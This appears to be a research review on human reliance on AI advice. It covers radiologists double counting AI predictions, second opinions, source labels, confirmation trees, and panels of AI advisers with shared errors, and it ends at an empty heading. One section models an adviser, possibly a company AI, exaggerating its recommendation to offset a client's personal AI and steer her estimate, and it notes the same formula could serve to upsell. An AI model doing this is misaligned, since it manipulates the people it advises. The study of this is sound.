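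Distrust of this tool is an unlikely explanation. Before they started, the radiologists read about its record and saw 50 example cases with its predictions. Only 16% said afterwards that it was inaccurate.

Another possible explanation is fear of liability. A radiologist who worries about missing a disease might raise her probability when the AI's is higher but not lower it when the AI's is lower. That would explain some of the harm from uncertain predictions, but not why radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, because in those cases they lowered their probabilities.

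The weights also differed between radiologists. With AI help, 48% of them became more accurate on average. Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses of the data in which neither experience nor unassisted accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, though those with a realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. That agrees with the experiment by He and colleagues, in which people who overrated themselves relied too little on the advice.

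### Why double counting does more harm than underweighting

Suppose a radiologist recommends follow-up whenever she thinks the probability of a finding is above one third. This is the right threshold if a missed finding is twice as bad as a false alarm, which is about how the typical participant seemed to weigh them. She puts the probability at 29%, and the AI prediction contains new evidence that should multiply the odds by 4. The correct probability is then about 62%. If she underweights the AI with a b of 0.26 but makes no other mistake, she ends at about 37%. That is much too low but still above the threshold, so she makes the right decision.

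If she had started at 20%, the correct answer would have been 50%, and she would have ended at 26%. She would have missed the follow-up with or without the AI. When she underweights the AI, she moves her estimate in the right direction but not far enough. Whenever that shift changes her decision, the correct probability is even further past the threshold. So on average, a radiologist who only underweights the AI can't do worse with it than without it.

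Agarwal and colleagues prove this for a radiologist who gives her own evidence a weight of exactly 1, but their estimate of the weight is slightly lower, at 0.88. A radiologist with that weight moves her own odds closer to even whenever she sees an AI prediction, which can cause some wrong decisions even if she doesn't double count.

Counting the same evidence twice can push a radiologist's estimate too far or in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have an opacity, which is about the rate in the experiment, and the AI's percentages are accurate. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%. The AI also predicts 40%, because of the same shadow. If the prediction adds no new information, she should stay at 40%. But 40% is above the usual rate of 15%, so the prediction looks like further evidence for an opacity. If she treats it as independent and gives it full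 weight, she ends at 72%. With the estimated weights of 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for her own assessment, she ends at about 50%.

Now suppose the shadow looks clearer to her and she puts the probability at 60%, while the AI prediction is 30%. Since the AI prediction is based on the same image and is lower than hers, she should probably become less confident. But 30% is still twice the usual rate, so a radiologist who double counts will take it as support. With the estimated weights, her estimate rises to about 64%.

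Agarwal and colleagues sorted their cases by how double counting would affect the radiologist's update. In 25% of cases, a radiologist who double counts should update in the right direction without overshooting, and AI help reduced the error by 9.5 points. In 52%, she should update in the right direction but might overshoot, and the error rose by 3.2 points. In the remaining 22%, she should update in the wrong direction, and the error rose by 4.2 points. Across all cases, these changes almost exactly cancel, which explains how an influential prediction can have no average effect. The sorting depends on the radiologist's own first reading, so chance variation in that reading may explain part of the differences.

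Giving the AI too little weight reduces the error from double counting. In the example with two readings of 40%, the radiologist ended only 10 points too high because she gave the prediction little weight. She would have ended 32 points too high if she had given it full weight. Training that persuaded radiologists to give the AI more weight, without teaching them to allow for the shared image, could therefore make some of their readings worse.

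### Assigning each case to a radiologist or to the AI

If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, showing them the AI prediction could never reduce their accuracy on average. A hospital would only have to decide whether a case justified the cost of a radiologist's time or could be left to the AI. Because radiologists don't combine the evidence correctly, Agarwal and colleagues considered a third option, having a radiologist read the case without seeing the prediction.

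Their proposed system runs the AI first and uses its prediction to decide who reads the X-ray. They assumed that the AI costs nothing to run, that a radiologist costs $10 per patient, and that the hospital can set the cost of a missed finding. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide nearly all cases alone if a missed finding costs less than $100. If a missed finding costs enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI prediction. Compared with having a radiologist read every case unaided, the best system made fewer costly errors and saved about $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient.

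There is reason to withhold the AI's predictions from a radiologist, because the cases that reach her are mainly those where the AI is uncertain, and uncertain predictions are the ones that made radiologists less accurate. When the AI is confident, she adds little, because she gives its prediction too little weight and takes as long as she would without it.

The advice depends on people continuing to make these mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if radiologists updated correctly, many more cases should go to radiologists who can see the prediction. Combining evidence worked better in a child protection trial, so the advice isn't a general argument against it.

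In a real system, radiologists could also infer that the AI was uncertain about the cases they received, if they learned that the hospital sends them only those the AI can't settle. They might then read more cautiously, or put in more or less effort, but the calculations assume that they would read as they did in the experiment. The calculations also treat each finding separately, although one X-ray can show several, and the AI might be confident about one and uncertain about another.

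### Averaging at a constant rate

Tong and colleagues have proposed a simpler, constant-weight account of how people use algorithms, in which people average their own estimate with the algorithm's using fixed weights, whether or not they have useful private information.

A radiologist who gives the AI the same weight in every case can be right on average and wrong in nearly every case. Suppose that in half of all cases she knows something decisive from the patient's history, so the AI should get a weight of 0.1, and in the other half she knows nothing beyond the image, so it should get 0.9. If she always gives it 0.5, a researcher who measured only her average weight would find no mistake, because 0.5 is the correct average. But she would be relying on the AI far too much in the first half of cases and far too little in the second.

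The radiology results partly fit the idea that people average the AI's prediction with their own estimate, since the AI influenced radiologists about as much with the patient history as without it. This doesn't prove that they averaged, because the same might be true of someone who correctly multiplied the odds. Averaging could also explain why uncertain predictions did harm. If a radiologist is rightly confident that a patient has no opacity and puts the probability at 5%, averaging that with a prediction of 40% will raise her estimate. The AI's predictions also seem to have been too high overall. In the group of 159 radiologists, they averaged about 31%, roughly twice the rate at which the specialists found the two conditions.

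The two accounts differ more clearly in other cases. This table uses the estimated weights for double counting, and an AI weight of 0.25 for averaging, chosen only as an illustration:

| Own estimate | AI prediction | Final estimate with averaging | Final estimate with double counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 14% | 10% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 30% | 53% | 64% |

When both estimates are 40%, averaging leaves the radiologist's estimate unchanged, and double counting raises it. In the last row, averaging and double counting move her estimate in opposite directions. An experimenter could therefore learn most from cases where the AI prediction is above the usual rate of disease but no higher than the radiologist's own estimate.

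Agarwal and colleagues' case for double counting rests mainly on their model fitting better than its rivals. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, note that it beat 11 other models in the first version of the radiology paper. But they re-analysed the radiologists' answers and found some signs of averaging. When the AI prediction was fairly certain, radiologists changed their estimates more if it contradicted an extreme estimate of their own than if they had started nearer the middle. Averaging would produce this pattern, because people who average move in proportion to the distance between their own estimate and the AI's. Kovach and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. The data used to fit the model are also least informative at the extremes, because Agarwal and colleagues treated probabilities below 5% as 5% and those above 95% as 95% when they calculated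 the odds.

The remedy depends on which account is right. If people average at a constant rate, they need help recognising when their private information is valuable, but if they double count, they need to know how much of the AI prediction is new to them.

### A recommendation without a probability

The "DGP" in the title of Kovach and colleagues' paper stands for data-generating process, the way a piece of information comes about. They studied people who receive an AI's recommendation without knowing how the AI reached it. In their experiment, 377 US residents looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person in each was over 21. An AI assistant then gave one of two predictions, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. They could earn a bonus based on the accuracy of one of their estimates.

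The AI was right about 76% of the time. If a probability above 50% counts as a judgment that the person was over 21, participants were right 62% of the time before the recommendation and 66% after it. The AI helped, unlike in the radiology experiment, but participants would have done much better by copying it. They left their estimate unchanged in 79% of cases.

Participants changed their estimates more when the AI disagreed with them. Those who had put the probability of "over 21" at 10% or less raised it from 3% to 32%, on average, when the AI recommended that answer. Those who started just below 50% moved by only about 8 points. When the recommendation confirmed a confident estimate, participants moved by less than 1 point.

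Grether's model can't easily produce this pattern, because in it moderate evidence barely changes the probability of someone who is almost certain. Kovach and colleagues found that a simpler rule predicted the average answers better. Under this rule, people do nothing if they already agree with the recommendation, and otherwise move part of the way to the nearest probability that would agree with it. With a boundary at 50%, the best estimate was 56% of the way, so someone who started at 10% and saw "over 21" would end at about 32%.

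This rule didn't describe everyone. Kovach and colleagues compared Grether's model with a more flexible version of the rule, in which each person has their own boundaries, and Grether's model was the better predictor for 38% of participants. The average curve therefore combines people who handle the same recommendation in different ways.

Most participants ignored the AI's agreement with them, which kept them from counting the same evidence twice but probably also wasted some of it. Participants and the AI agreed on 62.5% of the photographs. Given their accuracy, they would have been expected to agree on about 56% if their errors were unrelated, so their errors overlapped somewhat but far from completely. The AI's agreement was therefore some reason for a participant to be more confident. The radiologists were estimated to make the opposite mistake of treating repeated evidence as new.

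The form of the AI output may explain part of the difference. A radiologist who estimates 40% and sees a prediction of 40% has a number to interpret, whereas a participant who is 70% sure the answer is "Over 21" and sees "More likely Over 21" already agrees with the output and may see no reason to change their estimate.

Kovach and colleagues gave half of their participants the AI's accuracy, including how often it was right for people over and under 21. This made almost no difference to how they revised their estimates. A person can't tell from an overall accuracy rate whether the AI is likely to be right about a particular face, or whether it relied on the same features they noticed. Zonca and colleagues also found that accuracy figures didn't improve how people weighted advice, so publishing a system's accuracy probably does little on its own to help.

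### Old cases and an older classifier

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment read old cases, and no patient depended on their answers. This may not have affected the results much, because they were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The experiment also left out possible lawsuits, conversations with the treating doctor and earlier X-rays of the same patient, all of which could change how much a radiologist relies on an AI.

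The radiologists also had little chance to learn. Most read only 30 cases with AI help. Those who took part in four sessions read 120 cases with it, and their use of the AI didn't clearly improve from one session to the next. A radiologist who works with the same system for years and finds out what happened to her patients could learn where its predictions tend to fail. The experiment can't show how much of the double counting would remain after that kind of experience.

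CheXpert dates from 2019 and produces probabilities from an image without explanation. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to generative AI. A more accurate classifier would be confident more often, which should reduce the number of uncertain predictions that do harm. But a system that also read the patient's history would have much of the information that only the radiologist has now. Its predictions would overlap even more with her judgment, and she would have more opportunities to count the same evidence twice.

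## A second opinion shown beside an AI recommendation

An organisation worried that staff follow an AI system too readily could also show them a colleague's opinion. Disagreement between the two would give staff a reason to reconsider the AI's recommendation, but this may not help, because the colleague will also disagree with some recommendations that are right.

### Three experiments with film reviews

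Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with online workers. Each participant read 20 film reviews and decided whether each one was positive or negative, with an AI model's answer shown beside it. The model was right on 15 of the 20, judged by the reviewers' own star ratings. Participants did not commit to an answer before seeing the model's, unlike in a judge-advisor experiment.

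The second opinions came from real people. Lu and colleagues had 34 other workers judge the same reviews without seeing the AI's answers, then picked three groups of three. The "high agreement" workers had given the same answer as the AI 77% of the time, the "medium agreement" workers 50% and the "low agreement" workers 30%.

In the first experiment, 428 participants saw the AI's answer either alone or with a second opinion from one of these groups. All three kinds of second opinion reduced overreliance and increased underreliance. With high-agreement opinions, participants followed incorrect recommendations about 12 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about 6 points more often. Both changes were larger with low-agreement opinions.

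Accuracy did not change significantly. Overreliance fell by 12 points and underreliance rose by only 6, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the rise affected more reviews. Over 20 reviews, the average participant avoided about 0.6 errors and made about 0.9 new ones. If the two changes stayed the same size, the second opinion would improve accuracy only with an AI that was right less than about 66% of the time.

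Participants took longer when they saw medium- or low-agreement opinions. Those who saw low-agreement opinions were also more confident in their correct answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. Confidence in wrong answers did not differ clearly between any two groups.

In the second experiment, some of the 516 participants were told that the second opinion came from another worker, and others that it came from another AI model trained with a different algorithm. The opinions were the same human answers as before. Underreliance rose in all four groups that saw a second opinion, and overreliance fell in all but the group that saw high-agreement opinions attributed to an AI. Accuracy fell significantly in that group and in the group that saw low-agreement opinions attributed to a person.

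Lu and colleagues kept the answers the same and changed only their stated source, which had no significant effect on any measure of reliance. A real second AI could still have a different effect from a colleague, because two AI models may make many of the same mistakes.

These findings apply mainly to quick, low-stakes work. Participants spent only 5 to 8 seconds on a review of nearly 300 words, which takes most people more than a minute to read. They must have skimmed, and people who skim have more reason to lean on other people's answers. The statistical tests for reliance also treat each decision as independent, although every participant made 20, so they probably overstate how certain the results are.

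### Why disagreement lowered reliance on correct recommendations

Lu and colleagues also analysed individual reviews with a statistical model that does allow for repeated decisions by the same person. This table converts their estimates for high-agreement opinions into the chance that a typical participant followed the AI on a typical review:

| Second opinion | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
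| None | 87% | 79% |
| Agreed with the AI | 83% | 71% |
| Disagreed with the AI | 67% | 55% |

When the second opinion disagreed with the AI, participants followed the AI much less. The drop was similar whether the AI was right or wrong, so they evidently could not tell which of the two had made the mistake.

Participants followed the AI no more often when the second opinion agreed with it, although two matching answers should usually make people more confident. When the AI was wrong, they followed it less often if the second opinion agreed. Lu and colleagues suggest that people used the second opinions to judge how good the AI was in general. After a few disagreements, they would then have trusted it less on every review, including those where the second opinion agreed.

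The three high-agreement workers gave 60 answers in total and disagreed with the AI on 14 of them. The AI was right in 8 of those 14 cases (57%), so even when a worker from the best group disagreed with it, the AI was slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A participant who had read the review carefully could still have had good reasons to side with the worker.

The low-agreement workers were right only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The AI was right in 74% of cases when they disagreed with it and 78% when they agreed. Their opinions were therefore almost no help in deciding whether to follow the AI, yet they reduced reliance on it the most. The result resembles the dilution effect, except that participants could not have known the opinions were so uninformative, because they saw a stranger's answer with no record of the stranger's accuracy. Someone who assumes the stranger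 is about as accurate as the AI can reasonably treat a disagreement as a serious warning.

### Opinions on request

If second opinions do harm when the AI is right, it would be better to show them only when it is wrong. Nobody knows in advance when that is, but people may have some sense of it. In the third experiment, Lu and colleagues let some of the 336 participants press a button to request a high-agreement second opinion and others press one to request a low-agreement opinion, while the rest had no button.

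Among everyone who had the button, underreliance rose in both groups, while overreliance and accuracy did not change significantly. But the button avoided the increase in decision time.

But most participants never pressed the button. Only 31 people in the high-agreement group and 44 in the low-agreement group asked for a second opinion, so Lu and colleagues analyzed them separately. They matched each of these people with a participant who had no button but was similar in age, gender, education, programming knowledge and performance on a short test of reflective thinking.

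People who requested high-agreement opinions followed wrong recommendations 47% of the time, compared with 61% for matched participants. They did not reject significantly more correct recommendations. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the matched participants, a difference that could be due to chance. People who requested low-agreement opinions also followed fewer wrong recommendations, but they rejected more correct ones, and their accuracy did not change significantly.

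The high-agreement workers were more useful because their disagreements were better targeted. They disagreed with 18% of the AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, while the low-agreement workers disagreed with 69% and 73%. Lu and colleagues point out that high agreement isn't enough by itself. Someone who agrees with the AI whenever it is wrong and sometimes disagrees when it is right would make matters worse.

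There is little evidence here that people asked for a second opinion when they most needed one. In the high-agreement group, people who used the button asked for an opinion on 51% of the reviews where the AI was wrong and 47% of those where it was right. The difference in the other group was about as small, and even combined, the two differences could be due to chance.

The apparent benefit of asking may also reflect differences between the people who asked and those who didn't. People chose whether to press the button, and those who did had on average less education and less programming knowledge. Matching can correct for these differences, but not for unmeasured ones, such as how seriously people took the task. A careful worker may be more likely both to ask for a second opinion and to notice a wrong recommendation without one. With only 31 pairs, the study could also easily have missed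 a moderate rise in underreliance.

A better test would first ask all participants which reviews they want a second opinion on, and then show it to a random half of those who ask. That would compare people who had made the same choice. Alternatively, Lu and colleagues suggest letting the system decide when to show a second opinion, for example when the AI's own confidence is low.

### The same advice with a human or an AI label

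Lu and colleagues found no effect of the stated source, but it can matter when people see only one piece of advice. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave people identical advice and told some that it came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The advice was based on the average answer of about 50 people. Both groups heard that the source was 80% accurate.

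The main experiments had 436 participants and four tasks. Participants dated paintings, recognised American cities from photographs, identified sarcasm in online comments or judged from census data whether someone earned at least $50,000. They marked an answer on a sliding scale, saw the advice and could then move the marker. This table shows how often they moved it:

| Task | Advice labelled human | Advice labelled AI |
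|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Cities | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Sarcasm | 39.8% | 34.0% |
| Income | 41.8% | 47.5% |

Sarcasm was the only task where participants on average expected people to do better than an AI, and the only one where labelling the advice as human gave it more influence. But among participants who changed their answer, the label made no significant difference to how far they moved it relative to the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that people first decide whether to use advice and then how much to change their answer, and that the source affects only the first decision.

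When a study reports an average weight of advice of 0.4, it could mean that everyone moves 40% of the way towards the advice, or that 40% of people adopt it and the rest ignore it. In the second case, telling people more about the source might persuade some of those who ignore the advice to use it, without changing what the others do.

Evidence is mixed on whether beliefs about the source explain the difference. The pattern was similar in Britain but not statistically clear among participants in Asia. When Vodrahalli and colleagues told people that the advice on paintings was 65% or 95% accurate, the link with beliefs disappeared or seemed to reverse.

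The label also made no visible difference to 37 dermatologists who judged whether to biopsy a skin lesion. They changed their answers in about 30% of cases with either label, and accuracy rose from about 68% to 74% in both groups. The advice came from a real AI model that was right 83% of the time. With so few participants, the study could have missed small differences, and an anonymous human adviser is a poor substitute for a colleague the doctor knows and trusts.

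These results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues. A difference of about 6 points in how often people move a marker at all may change few yes-or-no answers. Also, Lu and colleagues changed the label of the second opinion, while the first recommendation always came from an AI.

### A second person only when human and AI disagree

In the film experiments, participants had to settle each disagreement themselves, and they did it badly. An organisation could instead settle disagreements with a fixed rule. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied one that they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

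1. One person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and the AI judges it separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without AI advice, and that answer is final.

For a yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as a majority vote between two people and an AI, but it saves the second person's time whenever the first two votes match. If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and all errors are independent, the accuracy of the rule is:

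h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

In the first term, the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong but both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right.

Now suppose that the AI instead advises one person, who keeps her answer when the AI agrees with it. When the AI contradicts her, she adopts its answer with probability k if it is right and f if it is wrong. Her accuracy is then:

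h × a + h × (1 − a) × (1 − f) + (1 − h) × a × k

Berger and colleagues estimate that when AI advice contradicts a person's own judgment, the person adopts it 34% of the time if it is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. At those rates, if people are right in 70% of cases and the AI in 80%, a person with AI advice would be right in 75%. A confirmation tree, in which a second person decides when the first person and the AI disagree, would be right in 83%. It would need the second person in 38% of cases.

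Real errors aren't independent, because cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too. Berger and colleagues therefore tested the rule on ten existing datasets, including one from Vodrahalli and colleagues' dermatologists. The datasets contained more than 41,000 human judgments about skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes, news headlines, reviews and criminal rearrest. For each case, they worked out what the rule would have decided with every possible pair of people who had judged the case without advice.

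The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, although in four datasets the margin of error included zero. The overall advantage was about 4.5 points. The tree needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases.

Using a second person's opinion gave more right answers than showing people the AI's advice because the two methods handled disagreement differently. In 100 typical cases, the AI correctly disagreed with the first person in about 21 and wrongly disagreed in about 13. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and against it in 47% of the cases where it was wrong, which gives about 21 right answers. People shown the AI's advice changed their minds in only 34% of the cases where it was right but kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong, which gives 17 or 18.

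People who got AI advice resisted it better than the tree did when it was wrong, scoring about 12 points higher on those cases, but they scored about 10 points lower when the AI was right. The tree did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. The tree could still be the worse choice where following a wrong AI output does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

To separate poor judgment of the advice from general reluctance to follow it, Berger and colleagues used signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing how people tell two kinds of events apart. It gives one score for discrimination and another for bias:

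discrimination = z(k) − z(f)

bias = −½ × (z(k) + z(f))

Here z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. A person who can't tell right advice from wrong has a discrimination of 0, and a positive bias means she tends to reject advice. Rates of 34% and 20% give a discrimination of about 0.4 and a bias of about 0.6. People therefore had only a weak sense of when the AI was right, and they stuck to their own answers too often.

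The tree works badly when the second person judges poorly. In one dataset, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right only 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Handing disagreements to a second person was therefore almost the same as tossing a coin. In some conditions of that study, people who saw the AI's answer with its accuracy or an explanation did better than the tree, and the AI alone would have done better still. Berger and colleagues also found that an unusually weak second person made the tree less accurate than AI advice, and they suggest having the best staff break ties.

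The comparison somewhat favours the tree, because the tree uses up to half a person more per case. A fairer comparison would give people with AI advice the same extra help. Also, no organisation used the rule in this study. In practice, the second person would know that the first two answers disagreed, and might treat the case as difficult or try to guess which answer came from the AI. The first person might also take less care, knowing that someone else would catch some of the errors.

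Still, the result supports keeping judgments separate until a rule combines them. The radiologists who saw AI predictions seem to have counted the same evidence twice, once in their own reading of the image and again in the AI's prediction. Under the confirmation tree, people never see the AI's answer, so they can't make this mistake. However, the rule gives all three votes equal weight even when their errors overlap.

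### When a client also asks a personal AI

The second opinion can also come from an AI that the client consults privately. A patient may ask ChatGPT about a doctor's recommendation, or an employee may check a company system's forecast with a chatbot. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models how an adviser should respond if the adviser can predict what the client's AI will answer but doesn't know whether the client will ask it. The adviser can be a person or a company's AI system.

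In their model, the client averages her own estimate with whatever advice she has, weighted by how precise she believes each source to be. Her own estimate m has a precision of 1, the adviser's recommendation A has a precision of a, and the personal AI's recommendation P has a precision of b. Her final estimate is:

- (m + aA) / (1 + a) if she doesn't ask the personal AI
- (m + aA + bP) / (1 + a + b) if she does

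The adviser wants the final estimate to be as close as possible to a target T. If the client asks the AI with probability p, the adviser's best recommendation is:

A = T + (T − m) / a + c × (T − P)

where c = (1 + 1/a) × pt / ((1 − p)(1 + t)² + p) and t = b / (1 + a)

The second term corrects for the client's own estimate, and the third offsets the influence of the personal AI. For example, a client expects a renovation to cost $40,000, her builder thinks it will cost $60,000, and a chatbot would estimate $50,000. Suppose that a is 4, b is 5 and the chance that she asks the chatbot is one half. If the builder says $60,000, her final estimate will be $56,000 without the chatbot and $53,000 with it. According to the formula, he should say $67,500, which will bring her final estimate to $62,000 without the chatbot and $56,000 with it.

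If the adviser knew that the client would ask a personal AI, he could say $77,500 and she would end at exactly $60,000. If he knew that she wouldn't ask, he could say $65,000 for the same result. His problem is therefore largest when he can't tell whether she will ask. In this model, a personal AI that everyone consulted would do him no harm.

The model assumes that clients take the recommendation at face value. If clients learned that builders exaggerate, they would discount what builders say, which would give builders a reason to exaggerate more. The target also doesn't have to be the truth, so a builder could use the same formula to sell a more expensive renovation.

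Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting game with 69 participants as part of a university course. Participants made a forecast, saw prepared advice labelled as coming from a company AI, a personal AI or a human expert, and revised their forecast. When the company AI was the only source, participants gave its advice an estimated weight of 0.65. When they also saw the personal AI's advice, the estimated weights were 0.37 for the company AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for their own forecast.

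Participants gave their own forecast the same weight as before, 0.35, so the 0.28 they gave the personal AI came entirely out of the company AI's weight. If the original weights were right and the personal AI deserved 0.28, this was a mistake, because participants should have reduced both original weights proportionally, to about 0.47 for the company AI and about 0.25 for their own forecast. The evidence is weak, though, because the two conditions used different tasks in a fixed order, and the estimate of 0.65 for the company AI's original weight has a margin of error from 0.42 to 0.79.

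In some rounds, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code but only 25% with a ten-character code, partly because many who tried ran out of time. Twenty participants never obtained it in any of these rounds. As in the film experiments, only some people got a second opinion when they had to ask for it.

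The last part of the game tested a simple way to offset the personal AI's error. When the personal AI's recommendation was below the true answer, the company AI's was the same distance above it, and vice versa. The average error was 24.9 with this policy and 30.3 without it, but the difference could be due to chance. Liu and Sinchaisri could construct these recommendations only because they already knew the true answers, which a real adviser would have to estimate.

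## Advice from several AI systems at once

A client who checks her builder's estimate with three chatbots will probably feel surer of the answer if all three agree than if she had asked only one. Their agreement should reassure her less if they tend to make the same mistakes, but she can't tell from their answers whether they do.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) ran two experiments with online workers to test how people use advice from a panel of AI advisers. In the first, 260 workers received advice from one, three or five AI advisers. In the second, another 88 received advice from three advisers with human faces and names.

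### Advisers from one random forest

Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind. Some used American census data from around 1994 to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000. Others used Florida court records to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and others predicted whether someone on a speed date would want to see their partner again. Participants answered, read the advice one adviser at a time, and answered again. On average, 64% of their first answers were right.

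The advisers were decision trees, simple models that make predictions by working through a series of questions about a case. For each task, Tsuchiya and Baba trained a random forest, a large collection of such trees, on 500 cases. Each tree learns from a random selection of cases and features, so two trees can disagree about the same person. The researchers kept only the trees that got exactly 35 of the 50 test cases right, which left 30 to 36 per task, and drew each participant's panel from these. Every adviser was therefore 70% accurate, but they could be wrong about different cases. The language model GPT-4o turned the main reasons for each tree's prediction into a short written explanation.

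### Three advisers helped more than five

In the income task, participants were right 70.6% of the time with one adviser and 73.7% with three. In the dating task, median accuracy rose from 64% to 68%. Panel size made no significant difference to predictions of reoffending, and five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task.

If the advisers' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right in 78% of cases and a majority of five in 84%. Tsuchiya and Baba argue that participants can't simply have been counting votes, because their accuracy would then have kept rising with five advisers. But trees trained on the same 500 cases probably share many errors. If so, two extra votes would have added little accuracy even for someone who always followed the majority.

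The number of AI advisers also had little effect on how often people changed their minds. When the advice contradicted their first answer on income, participants switched in 54% of cases with one adviser, 64% with three and 60% with five, and these differences were not significant. Agreement among the advisers had a much larger effect.

### Unanimous and divided panels

This table shows how often participants switched when the single adviser or the majority contradicted their first answer:

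| Advisers | Income, AI right | Reoffending, AI right | Dating, AI right | Income, AI wrong | Reoffending, AI wrong | Dating, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59% | 36% | 42% | 51% | 27% | 44% |
| Three, unanimous | 90% | 54% | 59% | 79% | 58% | 68% |
| Three, split 2–1 | 46% | 31% | 37% | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| Five, unanimous | 99% | 68% | 63% | 80% | 42% | 56% |
| Five, split 4–1 | 80% | 35% | 43% | 49% | 50% | 38% |
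| Five, split 3–2 | 31% | 22% | 24% | 32% | 16% | 33% |

When three advisers were unanimous and wrong about someone's income, participants who had been right gave up their answer 79% of the time. That fell to 40% when one adviser dissented. The questions had only two possible answers, so in these cases the dissenter always agreed with the participant. Having one of the three advisers agree with them significantly reduced participants' overreliance in all three tasks, but it also made them less likely to accept a correction when the majority was right.

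The benefit of a dissenter is less clear with five advisers. Compared with a unanimous panel, one dissenter significantly reduced how often people switched in the reoffending and dating tasks, but not in the income task. When the majority was wrong, one dissenter had no significant effect in any task, and people in the reoffending task switched more often with a dissenter (50%) than without one (42%). These percentages rest on few cases per person because five advisers were rarely all wrong together.

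Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that wide disagreement confused people. Advice improved accuracy in all three tasks when five advisers split 4–1, but in none when they split 3–2. After a 3–2 split, confidence also fell significantly in the income and reoffending tasks. But in the final questionnaire, people with five advisers did not rate the advice as significantly more confusing than people with one did. Alternatively, a 3–2 majority may not have been accurate enough to help much.

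The researchers also did not control which cases produced agreement. Advisers agree more often on easy cases, so the comparison mixes the effects of a dissenter and a harder case. Each participant had a different draw of trees, so some people should have seen unanimous advice on a case where others saw a split. Comparing their answers to the same case would largely separate the two effects.

### Evidence or social pressure

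People can follow a majority because they think it is probably right (informational conformity) or because they don't want to stand out (normative conformity). Tsuchiya and Baba found signs of both. One participant wrote, "When the AI panels formed a majority, I felt I had to go along."

Most participants reported little pressure, though. Average ratings were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. In the first experiment, people who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the six groups with several advisers.

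The second experiment gave three advisers photographs, names and a conversational tone, which should have strengthened any social pressure. One participant complained that an adviser called William was "a bit pushy", but participants' accuracy and reliance on the advisers did not differ significantly from those of people with plain advisers. The results therefore fit better with people treating the advisers' agreement as evidence than with people wanting to conform.

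### Three systems that agree

Suppose three systems each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. All three are right in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 3%. A unanimous answer is therefore right about 93% of the time. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the general formula for K independent advisers who are each right with probability p:

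chance that a unanimous answer is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^K)

Now suppose that in half of all cases the three systems repeat the same website, which is right 70% of the time, and in the other half they answer independently. Each system is still 70% accurate. This table compares the two situations, and adds three identical copies of one system:

| | Independent errors | Shared source in half of cases | Identical copies |
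|---|---|---|---|
| All three right | 34% | 52% | 70% |
| Split | 63% | 32% | 0% |
| All three wrong | 3% | 16% | 30% |
| Unanimous answers that are right | 93% | 76% | 70% |
| Majority answers that are right | 78% | 74% | 70% |

Shared errors make agreement more common but less informative. A user who assumes that the systems are independent will be 93% sure of a unanimous answer that has only a 76% chance of being right. She can't discover this from a single case, because three matching answers look the same whether they are right or wrong. Over many cases, she might notice that the systems disagree less than independent systems would. Sasahara and colleagues use the term "dissent deficit" for the gap that remains after adjusting for easy questions and differences in accuracy.

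Disagreement can mislead people too. If 20 independent advisers are each 90% accurate, their majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two of them will disagree with it about 61% of the time. A user who treats any such disagreement as a sign of failure will reject excellent advice.

A narrow majority deserves less weight than a wide one. In another example from Sasahara and colleagues, a majority of 14 independent advisers who are each 70% accurate is right 94% of the time overall, but only 85% when the vote is 8 to 6. Each dissenting vote cancels one vote for the majority, so a 4–1 majority deserves as much weight as three unanimous advisers, and a 3–2 majority as much as one adviser alone.

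Tsuchiya and Baba's participants gave a 3–2 majority less weight than a single adviser. When the majority contradicted their first answer in the income task, they switched 30% of the time, compared with 54% for a single adviser. The pattern was the same in the other two tasks. If the advisers were independent and equally accurate, this would be underreliance. But real splits tend to occur on hard cases, where the majority may be right less than 70% of the time, so some of the caution may have been justified.

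### Shared mistakes among language models

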